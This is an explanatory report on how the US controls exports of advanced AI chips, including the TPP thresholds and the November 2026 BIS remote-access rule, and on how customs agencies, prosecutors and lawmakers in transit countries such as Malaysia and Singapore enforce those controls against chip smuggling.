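# How customs agencies, prosecutors and lawmakers enforce AI chip export controls

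## Chip export controls and the role of transit countries

Export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain powerful processors to certain countries or buyers. The United States introduced its main controls in October 2022, aimed chiefly at China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS justified the controls on military grounds, saying that advanced chips speed up supercomputing and the training of AI models, which can help a state design weapons and run surveillance.

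Chips have reached China despite the export controls, many of them through a third country, either physically or only on paper. Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan come up most often as transit countries. US officers cannot search a warehouse or arrest a freight forwarder in any of them, so stopping a shipment there depends mostly on local officials and law.

### Which chips the United States controls

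Here, an advanced AI chip means a data-centre processor powerful enough to fall under one of two entries on the US control list. Entry 3A090 covers the chip, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain it. BIS set the thresholds in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replacing a more complicated test from 2022.

The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP). The text in the Federal Register (2023) defines it as:

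TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, so the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the number of bits in the longest input to the multiplication. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

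The H100 is the Nvidia chip that analysts most often use as a unit of comparison. For the more powerful of its two versions, Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That speed assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only the speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, or 1,979. Datasheets already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 1,979 is the value of "2 × MacTOPS" and doesn't need to be doubled. Multiplying it by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so the TPP is the same.

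The threshold is 4,800, and an H100's TPP is more than three times that. Somebody who missed the asterisk would get 31,664. An H100 is over the threshold either way, but the same mistake could misclassify a chip close to the line. For a whole server, BIS instructs licence applicants to add up the TPP of the chips inside, according to instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, so a server with eight H100s has a TPP of 126,656.

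A data-centre chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls under the strictest part of the entry if its performance density (TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could stay under a TPP of 4,800 by making smaller chips and selling more of them.

Whether a chip export needs a US licence depends on the destination as well as the chip. The 2023 rule required licences for exports to China and a list of other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. BIS reviewed applications for China with a presumption of denial. Malaysia and Singapore were not on the list, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could buy H100s without a US licence. A breach occurred only if someone then sent the chips on without a required licence.

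The US has changed the rules several times since. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put Singapore and about 150 other countries in a middle tier with limited access to chips, but BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licences for China case by case for chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, though unlicensed shipments remained illegal, according to the Institute for Progress in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). In November 2026, BIS extended the licence requirement to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, according to the National Law Review (2026).

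### Why US rules follow a chip abroad, and why local officers cannot enforce them

US jurisdiction over these chips continues after they leave the factory and applies even if they have never been in the United States. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all US-origin goods "wherever located". That provision alone would not cover most Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes and packages them in Taiwan, as Tom's Hardware notes in *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

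BIS closes the gap with a foreign direct product rule. The rule brings a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if its maker used specified US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major part of that plant, is a product of such technology. Most rules of this type also require a particular destination or buyer, but the one for advanced AI chips applies to goods bound for "any location worldwide". A controlled chip also stays under US jurisdiction after a foreign company builds it into a server.

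A chip under US jurisdiction may need a licence each time somebody re-exports it, that is, sends it from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian company that ships an H100 server from Johor to Shenzhen without a BIS licence breaks US law, even if no American took part in the deal.

A customs officer in Johor gets the authority to open a crate, demand papers or detain goods from Malaysian statutes. If the exporter broke only a US rule, the officer has no legal ground to hold the shipment. The BIS text likewise includes a reminder that complying with US rules does not release anyone from duties under foreign law.

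A member of Singapore's parliament asked in April 2026 whether the government was investigating local companies over a US indictment for chip diversion. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, answered that "Singapore will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws", according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs in *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had explained a year earlier in an *Oral Reply to Supplementary Question* (2025) that any of the world's 200 or so countries can announce its own export restrictions, and Singapore has no legal duty to enforce them all. Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows control regimes that many states have agreed on, while the US chip controls are unilateral. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told parliament in the *Oral reply to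 PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025) that Singapore Customs helps foreign investigators, but only as far as Singapore law permits.

An officer in a transit country therefore needs an offence under local law. The obvious candidate is a false customs declaration. In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies' server purchases for possible false declarations. A missing permit can also be an offence where the law requires one, as Malaysia's has since 2025.

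Customs officers check declarations and inspect or detain goods at the border, while trade ministries draw up control lists and grant or refuse permits. Police investigate the people and companies behind a shipment, and prosecutors decide on charges and have to prove them in court.

### One shipment from factory to final buyer

Suppose a factory in Taiwan builds twenty servers, each with eight H100 chips, for a Malaysian cloud company. The company's order names its own data centre in Johor as the end user, meaning the party that will run the machines.

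Suppose a cargo plane carrying crates of AI chips refuels in Manila without unloading them. The chips are in **transit** through the Philippines because they cross the country in the same vehicle. In Singapore, handlers move the crates from the plane to a lorry bound for Malaysia. Moving goods from one vehicle to another on the way to somewhere else is called **transshipment**. The lorry takes the crates to a warehouse in a **free trade zone**, where companies can land, store and re-export goods without paying ordinary import duties and with lighter customs formalities. Three weeks later, a forwarder relabels the crates as office equipment and flies them to a buyer in Shenzhen.

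The flight to Shenzhen and the journey from Taiwan to Johor are both **re-exports**, because each moved chips under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another. The journey to Johor needed no US licence before November 2026. The flight is also **diversion**, because the servers went to a different user and destination from the ones on the order.

Re-export and diversion often coincide in smuggling cases, but either can happen alone. With a BIS licence and accurate paperwork, the company could have lawfully re-exported the servers to Shenzhen. It could also have diverted them without re-exporting them, by handing them to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in the building next door. Customs officers would have had no reason to inspect that transfer, since nothing would have crossed a border.

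Countries define transit and transshipment differently and require different paperwork for each, so the same shipment might need a permit at one port but not at the next.

### Why trade figures mislead

If the cloud company asked for the invoice to go to its Singapore office, Nvidia would record the sale under Singapore, wherever the servers went. Many customers do this, and the resulting sales figure for Singapore is widely misunderstood in the debate over export controls.

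Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, or US$10.2 billion, in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to the Singapore-based analyst Kevin Chen in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*. Nvidia assigns revenue by the customer's billing address in its filing, and Wccftech quotes the company as saying that customers use Singapore for "centralized invoicing". The total also includes gaming chips. Only about 1% of the chips are used in Singapore, according to 2025 statistics cited by HeadTopics in *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the vast majority of advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

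Tan said in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore came to less than 1% of Nvidia's worldwide revenue. Since Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's billing, that would mean less than a twentieth of what Nvidia billed to Singapore arrived there. The 1% figure rests on the government's own checks, although Nvidia had also told investors that shipments to Singapore were "insignificant".

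Nvidia's explanation for the other nineteen-twentieths is that many customers buy through Singapore entities for products bound for the United States and other Western countries, according to the *Press statement on whether DeepSeek gained access to US export-controlled chips* (2025) from Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry. The explanation is plausible and shows that the 22% doesn't measure smuggling, but it doesn't rule smuggling out. An honest regional purchasing office and a front company would both produce Singapore invoices for goods delivered elsewhere. Singapore Customs also cannot seize goods that never land in Singapore, so investigators have only company records to work from.

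Customs statistics record where goods went, but only in broad categories. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose 366% in the year to March 2025, under a customs heading that also covers laptops. Malaysia was also in a data-centre boom, with nearly US$100 billion of investment since 2021, so its server imports would be expected to rise steeply even without smuggling. Tariff codes can help officers choose which crates to open, but a rising total under one code is weak evidence of smuggling.

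China recorded US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, compared these records in a September 2026 analysis on the group's *Geopolitics of AI* page. She calls the gap consistent with about US$3 billion of smuggled chips. The gap could have other causes, because importing countries often record where goods were made and exporting countries where they were sent, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter the export statistics. Still, a gap this large, in this product and on this route, is hard to explain by differences in record-keeping alone.

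### How many chips reach China

The cases that outsiders can document shipment by shipment are small. C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia towards Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about US$13.4 million in total, Diario TI reports in *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. Any larger figure relies on allegations, modelling or both.

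The best current estimate with a published method comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also by Juniewicz. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. The central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips and would mean that smuggling supplied roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

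Juniewicz estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts with chips that left legitimate supply chains. She added up the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated and raised it to account for undetected diversion. This gave a median of 530,000.

The second estimate starts with the black market inside China. She multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one handles a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result was 700,000. The final estimate combines the two, with more weight on the first.

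Epoch's estimate depends on an uncertain detection rate. Epoch assumes that the known cases make up between 10% and 80% of all diversion, with 25% as the middle guess, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Nobody knows the real rate, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes the implied total eightfold.

The other is that nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases. In one, US prosecutors charged three men in March 2026 over servers from the US manufacturer Supermicro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about US$2.5 billion worth of servers and that most of these went on to China, though the indictment specifies only US$510 million worth that did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia could account for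 about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies evading the controls, and the charges against the three men are allegations unless proved in court. If the allegations in either case proved unfounded, Epoch would have to redo its first calculation.

Earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch's figure for the same year is 169,000, but the similarity is only weak confirmation because Epoch borrowed much of its black-market model from CNAS. Most of the growth since then comes from 2025, when Epoch thinks smugglers moved larger volumes and switched to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips.

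The newest estimate is much higher. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the restricted Nvidia hardware in China draws more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, and wrote that the US Commerce Department had reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis gave no chip count, but Tom's Hardware, in *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*, calculated one from the power rating of each chip. It got 1.5 million if all were B200s, a Blackwell model, or 2.1 million if all were H200s. Both totals exceed the top of Epoch's range, perhaps partly because Epoch stopped counting at the end of 2025. The conversion from power to chips may also explain some of the difference, since the totals would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts includes power for cooling and the rest of the server.

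US officials believe that at least 115,000 restricted chips have got past the controls, according to Bloomberg sources cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. That minimum is consistent with both Epoch's and SemiAnalysis's estimates. Until SemiAnalysis publishes its counts, Epoch's range remains the better guide for the years up to 2025, though the true figure could well lie in the upper half of that range.

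## Deciding whether to enforce another country's controls

A government in a transit country can ignore smuggled AI chips without breaking its own laws. The country's ports and data centres earn money from the chip trade, and stopping diversion mainly benefits US security. Malaysia still began requiring permits in July 2025, after four months of growing US pressure. Singapore has declined to enforce US controls as such, but it investigates companies that lie to its customs service. Since November 2026, a US rule has made both countries' access to chips depend partly on how well they police the trade.

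### How Malaysia came to act

In March 2025, the US government asked Malaysia to monitor shipments of Nvidia chips entering the country. Such a request creates no legal duty, and Malaysia could agree to it without changing its rules.

By June, Malaysia's trade ministry was examining press reports about a Chinese company that had trained language models on Nvidia-equipped servers in the country. In early July, President Trump sent Malaysia a letter setting a 25% tariff on its exports to the United States, with a higher rate for goods that other countries routed through Malaysia to avoid the tariffs on their own exports. News reports also described a US plan to restrict AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July, the ministry announced that shipments of high-performance US-origin AI chips would need a permit.

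The ministry said it wanted to close gaps in regulation and prevent illegal trade, Ying Xian Wong reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. Chan Mun Chun, an analyst at TA Securities, told Wong that the ministry was trying to avoid becoming a target of chip controls. The timing supports Chan's explanation, because Malaysia had known since March what Washington wanted but changed its rules only when it faced a specific loss. The tariff letter and the reported chip plan came within days of each other, though, so the timing can't show which mattered more.

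Malaysia may have hoped its permit rule would head off the reported curbs, and sixteen months passed without them. The rule may not be the reason, because for part of that time Washington was also trying to avoid tension with China and had its own reasons to delay new chip controls.

In October 2025, Malaysia and the United States signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, whose Article 5.2 deals with export controls. Opposition politicians in Malaysia attacked the agreement as a surrender of sovereignty. Unlike an informal request, a treaty clause gives Washington a written commitment to cite in later talks. But a treaty has no force in Malaysian courts until the country writes it into domestic law, so a customs officer could not seize a crate under Article 5.2 alone.

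### The US licence rule of November 2026

BIS released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it. It is an interim final rule, which means it is binding before BIS has finished collecting comments. The comment period runs until mid-January 2027.

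Anyone who sends advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a BIS licence. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

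The main safeguard in these countries had been the 2023 requirement for a licence whenever the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, which BIS restated in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items for Entities*. But a smuggler could get around it by setting up a front company with a local owner on paper, and a seller who believed the paperwork would ship without a licence. Under the new rule, almost every buyer without a US parent has to go through BIS, which can look into the buyer before the chips leave.

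The rule also covers transfers within each of the five countries. If the Malaysian cloud company in the earlier example sold its twenty servers to another Malaysian firm, the sale would now need a US licence. Malaysian customs would be unable to notice the sale because the servers would never reach a port.

Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, provided that the supplier sends BIS a monthly report. According to the National Law Review, the report must name the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A US cloud company's data centre in Johor can therefore keep receiving chips much as before, while a Malaysian-owned competitor nearby has to wait for a licence. The reports help officers at a Malaysian port only if BIS passes the information on.

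#### The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies

A separate control applies worldwide and concerns how data centres use their chips after delivery. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips had been renting time on them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that Southeast Asian countries moved up the list of top AI chip importers partly because data centres there served this demand.

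A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries under US arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Since one H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the number of chips that reaches the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. The National Law Review calculates that 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips are enough, or four of the large racks in which Nvidia sells them. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the machines between buildings, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as one.

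"Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability. BIS expects a supplier to find out how the data centre screens its customers and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the supplier knew, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant volume". It exempted computing power used only for recommender systems, such as the software that ranks products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement.

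The twenty servers in the example have a combined TPP of about 2.5 million, so their owner could rent them all to Chinese customers and stay far below the limit. But it might still break the 2023 rule, which BIS now reads as covering any case in which a Chinese company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. BIS maintains that the rule always meant this, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves, according to the law firm Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Many operators in Southeast Asia had thought that renting was lawful.

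They had good reason to think so. BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over such services. The House of Representatives passed the bill, but it has not become law. The law firm WilmerHale therefore doubts whether BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds*, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports the rule but told the Hindustan Times that Commerce Department lawyers had concluded in the mid-2000s that no such authority existed (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*).

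A court challenge could remove the limit on renting but leave the five-country licence requirement in place, because that requirement covers shipments of goods, which BIS has regulated for decades. The licence requirement is also the part that affects the work of customs services in transit countries.

### What BIS asks of transit governments

BIS decides licence applications for the five countries case by case, considering the effect on US national security and foreign policy, as it would for any sensitive export. It also considers how effective the destination country's export controls are and how well that country coordinates with BIS on enforcement.

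A Malaysian company's application can therefore fail because of something Malaysian customs did or failed to do. The company does not control customs, but it has influence with its own government. Data-centre operators, who would normally prefer lighter regulation, now have a commercial reason to ask their government for stricter border checks. This incentive may be the most effective part of the review policy, because a trade ministry can ignore a foreign agency more easily than it can ignore the country's largest investors.

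BIS also said it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and may consider restricting imports from them, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It may also impose new licence requirements or lower a country's standing under the export rules. The people and companies involved could face temporary export bans or be placed on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties who may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Import restrictions are the most serious of these threats for an exporting country like Malaysia, because they could cover goods unrelated to computing. They are also the least certain, because BIS has said only that it may consider them, and a country could have many undetected smugglers without its government tolerating any.

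#### Why the United Arab Emirates gets better terms

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows that a government can win easier access by other means. In July 2026, BIS approved the UAE government and certain companies to receive advanced AI chips without a licence, and the November rule kept that exemption. Other buyers in the UAE need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve their applications, while buyers in Malaysia or Singapore get no such presumption.

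| Who receives the chips | US licence needed? | How BIS reviews an application |
|---|---|---|
| Company in one of the five countries, without a US parent | Yes | Case by case, considering the country's own enforcement |
| US-owned company in one of the five countries | No, if the supplier reports monthly | Not applicable |
| Approved company in the UAE | No | Not applicable |
| Other company in the UAE | Yes | Presumption of approval |
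| Data centre anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Yes | Case by case |

In *News and Updates* (2026), BIS gave several reasons for favouring the UAE: its commitment to preventing diversion, its military partnership with the United States, its support for a US military operation, and its promise to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Malaysia's trade minister could reasonably conclude that money and military ties count for at least as much as seizures at the port. That weakens the incentive in the review policy, because a country has less need to build an expensive inspection service if it can get good terms by investing in the United States, and it can't be sure that building one would earn it those terms.

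Singapore appears to be looking for its own arrangement. After the November rule came out, two Singapore ministries said they had talked to US authorities about ways to give Singapore companies "trusted access", according to a Romanian-language Mediafax report, *SUA iau măsuri pentru a bloca accesul de la distanță al Chinei*.

### What a government stands to gain and lose

The clearest reason to cooperate is access to chips, which data centres need to operate. Yet losing that access would do only modest harm to the wider economy. CIMB, one of Malaysia's largest banks, estimated that in the worst case, growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower, a loss of roughly US$1 billion of output.

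That figure looks small beside the nearly US$100 billion of investment in Malaysia's data centres, partly because the country imports the servers. When a data centre in Johor buys US$3 million of servers from Taiwan, the purchase raises Malaysia's investment and its imports by the same amount, so the two cancel out in GDP. Malaysia keeps the construction work, the electricity sales and a fairly small number of permanent jobs. The exemption for US-owned companies limits the damage further. Wong names Microsoft and Google among the big investors in Malaysia, and neither needs a licence under the five-country requirement. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is another big investor but is not exempt.

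CIMB's worst case suggests that the chip rule alone gives Malaysia only a moderate reason to spend money on enforcement. A tariff or an import restriction would be a much stronger reason. This is consistent with Malaysia's action in July 2025, when it faced both a chip plan and a tariff letter.

However, enforcing another country's controls risks driving away transit business. Ports and airports compete on speed, and a forwarder whose cargo sits in a Malaysian shed for a week may use Bangkok next time. Losing the AI chip trade itself would barely affect a port's traffic. Epoch's central estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips would fill about 58,000 eight-chip servers over several years, while Singapore's port handles the equivalent of more than 40 million standard containers in a single year. The lost business would come from delays to legitimate cargo. An AI server looks much like any other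 server from the outside, so officers searching for a few hundred AI servers may delay thousands of others. Malaysia's economy depends heavily on electronics exports, and such delays would affect its manufacturers.

China is the largest trading partner of both Malaysia and Singapore, and it could punish a government that helped to enforce controls aimed at Chinese companies. A transit country can reduce this risk through the wording of its law, because a permit requirement for a type of chip, whatever its destination, is easier to defend to Beijing than a ban that names China. Malaysia's rule applies only to chips of US origin, however, so Chinese officials can easily tell that the idea came from the United States.

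Smuggling also harms the transit country directly. Smugglers use false paperwork, and a customs service that accepts it for servers will have trouble enforcing rules about drugs or weapons. Smuggling damages the country's reputation with foreign suppliers, who may start refusing orders from honest local companies. These harms would exist even without pressure from Washington, although they evidently had not been enough to make Malaysia act before July 2025.

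### Singapore's position and Malaysia's

US policymakers may underestimate the case for Singapore's policy of enforcing only its own laws. Singapore trades with many countries, including China, which has export controls of its own. If Singapore seized chips because they were on a US list, it would struggle to justify not seizing minerals that were on a Chinese one.

US policy has also been unstable. Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS changed its plans for Singapore three times and loosened its rules for China. A parliament that had copied each US rule into local law would have had to rewrite the law repeatedly, and its prosecutors would have been charging people under rules that the US had since dropped.

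Singapore's position has a practical drawback, because its investigators need a breach of Singapore law. In November 2026 the government confirmed that it had investigated Megaspeed over "potential false declarations", The Korea Times reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia and may then have gone somewhere else, contrary to what someone had declared in Singapore. If the exporter had honestly believed that the servers would stay in Malaysia, and a buyer there had later decided to send them on, the declaration would have been true when the exporter made it, and a false-declaration charge would fail even though the chips had ended up in the same place.

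Malaysia's permit requirement avoids part of this problem. An exporter who ships without a required permit commits an offence even if they haven't lied to anyone. But Malaysia has to run a permit system for goods that mainly concern another country, and its officials have to decide which shipments to approve.

Malaysia presents the permit rule as a defence of its own law, much as Singapore presents its fraud investigations. Its trade ministry said in July 2025 that it would not tolerate "the misuse of its jurisdiction for illicit trading activities", and in November 2026 that the country would not let others use it to get around export controls. A government can therefore object on sovereignty grounds to taking orders from Washington and still pass a law that covers the same shipments. The objection is stronger against a general promise to follow whatever the US decides in future, because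 the country would then be giving up the power to decide for itself.

### Whether pressure produces lasting enforcement

US pressure produces announcements. Malaysia announced its permit rule within days of the reports about US curbs. In November 2026, its government said it was investigating whether companies had re-exported chips, and the trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Both statements came in the week when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. The ministry's inquiry of June 2025 had also followed press reports, which suggests that Malaysia relies heavily on the news to prompt enforcement instead of finding its own cases.

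Public statements can overstate or understate how much a government enforces. Governments often keep investigations quiet, so a statement made during a scandal may describe work that began long before, as it did in Singapore. According to a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, cited by The Korea Times, Commerce agents and Singapore law enforcement inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed its former head together before the Justice Department took over the US criminal case. Singapore rejects any duty to enforce US controls, but it had given US investigators practical help that the public heard little about.

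BIS's decision to put Malaysia on the November list is some evidence, but not proof, that the permit rule had failed. Fedasiuk told the Hindustan Times that the Southeast Asian countries on the list had been hubs either for transshipment or for renting chips to Chinese AI companies. His example was Thailand, where, according to the White House, the Chinese company Moonshot used Nvidia servers to train its Kimi K3 model. A permit rule at the border would not have prevented that, because the servers could do the work without leaving the country.

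Politics in Washington also affected the timing. In its announcement, BIS described the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained the week before that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. On the day BIS released the rule, Trump defended sales of chips below the most advanced level as "a good thing, not a bad thing", CBS News reported in *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI*.

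If a US commerce secretary may delay action against a suspected smuggler to protect relations with China, a minister in a transit country such as Malaysia, with more to lose from a quarrel with Beijing, can delay for the same reason. When pressure rises and falls with US politics, transit governments also have a reason to do something visible while it is high and wait for it to pass.

The licence requirement could work differently from the threats of 2025 because it stays in force after it is announced. Malaysian companies will keep applying for chips, and BIS can consider Malaysia's record each time. This would change enforcement at the port only if BIS treated applications more favourably when a country's enforcement improved, and that country's government could see the connection. By early December 2026, the rule had been in force for little more than two weeks, too short a time to tell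 whether BIS will use it this way.

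## Writing the law that customs and prosecutors need

Before a Malaysian customs officer can stop relabelled crates of AI servers bound for Shenzhen, Malaysian law has to define the goods precisely enough for the officer to identify them from a datasheet. It has to require a permit for export, transit and transshipment, and preferably for brokering (arranging a sale between two foreign countries). Officers need powers to demand documents, search premises and seize goods. Prosecutors need an offence that sets out what the accused must have known or intended. All of this also has to apply in free trade zones, or smugglers will work from there.

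Many countries put these provisions in a strategic trade law, which controls exports of military goods and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses). Malaysia's law has nearly all of them, but its main control list does not include AI chips as such. To control them, the government relies on a clause about weapons of mass destruction, which may not cover ordinary commercial sales.

### What Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act provides

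Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act in 2010, after the UN Security Council called on governments to control exports that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) runs most of the permit system. According to MITI's *FAQ*, the Strategic Items List reflects international control regimes and UN resolutions. Under section 7, the minister can add "any items" to the list by order in the Gazette, the government's official journal.

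Under section 9, nobody may export a product on the list, transship it or bring it in transit without a permit, whatever the buyer plans to do with it. Products that are not on the list fall under section 12, a catch-all control. An exporter must notify the authorities 30 days before shipping such a product, but only if there is reason to think it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Section 12 covered only exports until the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) extended it to transit and transshipment.

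The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) defines these movements broadly. Goods are in transit if somebody brings them into Malaysia in order to take them out again, whether or not anyone unloads them or moves them to another vehicle. Transshipment is narrower. It requires unloading the goods and putting them on a vehicle out of the country under a through bill of lading or a similar document for the whole journey. If the crates fly from Taipei to Kuala Lumpur under one air waybill, sit in a warehouse for three weeks and fly on to Shenzhen under another, that may not count as transshipment. The Act still covers the shipment as an export, because taking goods out of Malaysia by land, sea or air is enough.

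The definition of "export" also covers free trade zones. Malaysian law treats these zones as outside the country for many customs purposes, such as import duty. But the Strategic Trade Act refers to taking goods out of Malaysia, not out of its customs territory, so a warehouse in a free zone has no special status under the Act. MITI has confirmed this for AI chips in both industrial and commercial free zones.

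Parliament decided in 2017 that goods count as exported once customs has cleared them at the last station on their route, or once a handler has loaded them onto a vehicle that is about to leave. Officers can therefore take crates off a plane on the tarmac, and the prosecutor can charge a completed offence instead of having to prove an attempt.

#### What officers can do, and where their powers stop

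Section 28 of the 2010 bill lets officers stop and search any vehicle or premises, demand permits and other records, seize goods and arrest suspects. They can also recall a ship or aircraft that has already left a Malaysian port. Other sections allow searches without a warrant, access to computer data and interception of communications. Nine agencies hold these powers, including customs, the police and the central bank. The Act also applies to people of any nationality and to offences outside Malaysia, although the police would still have to gain custody of a suspect who lives abroad.

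These legal powers are strong, but officers may not use them fully, because MITI tells exporters that customs will let a shipment leave while officials evaluate whether it is strategic. The advice covers strategic goods in general, and for most of them a late evaluation is better than none. For AI servers, letting the shipment leave would defeat the purpose of the controls, because Malaysian officers can't seize servers that have reached China.

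The Act does not cover imports. MITI cannot use it to demand a permit when servers arrive, so its first chance to examine them comes when they are about to leave. In November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that if a company buys graphics processors for its own data centre, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His government is considering a separate law on data centres to fill that gap.

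Malaysia's brokering rules leave another gap. A broker has to register only when dealing in listed items, and only after learning of or suspecting a weapons-related use. A middleman in Kuala Lumpur could arrange the sale of unlisted servers from Taiwan straight to Shenzhen without any Malaysian permit. The chips would never enter Malaysia, so the rules on export and transit would not apply either.

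#### Penalties

The penalties depend on the exporter's state of mind. For a breach of section 12 involving goods other than arms, the maximum penalties are:

- for a person who knew the shipment was unlawful or meant to evade the permit requirement, ten years in prison, a fine of RM10 million (roughly US$2.5 million) or both
- for a person who did not, five years, RM5 million or both
- for a company, RM20 million or RM10 million on the same distinction

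The lower tier is useful to prosecutors because people in the middle of a supply chain can often plausibly claim that they didn't know the permit rules. But "knowledge" in the penalty clause means knowledge that the shipment was unlawful. The prosecutor must separately prove what triggered the duty to notify, which under section 12 is a connection with weapons. An exporter who had no reason to suspect such a connection has not committed the lesser offence either.

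The 2010 bill set these figures as minimums, so an intentional breach would have brought at least ten years in prison or a fine of at least RM10 million. In 2017 Malaysia's Parliament turned the minimums into maximums, with the stated aim of making the law friendlier to trade. A judge can now impose a small fine. Even the maximum of RM20 million may not deter a big smuggling operation. It is about 1% of the value of the servers that US prosecutors allege went to China in the Supermicro case, which they put at US$510 million or more. A prosecutor could raise the total fine by bringing a separate charge for each shipment.

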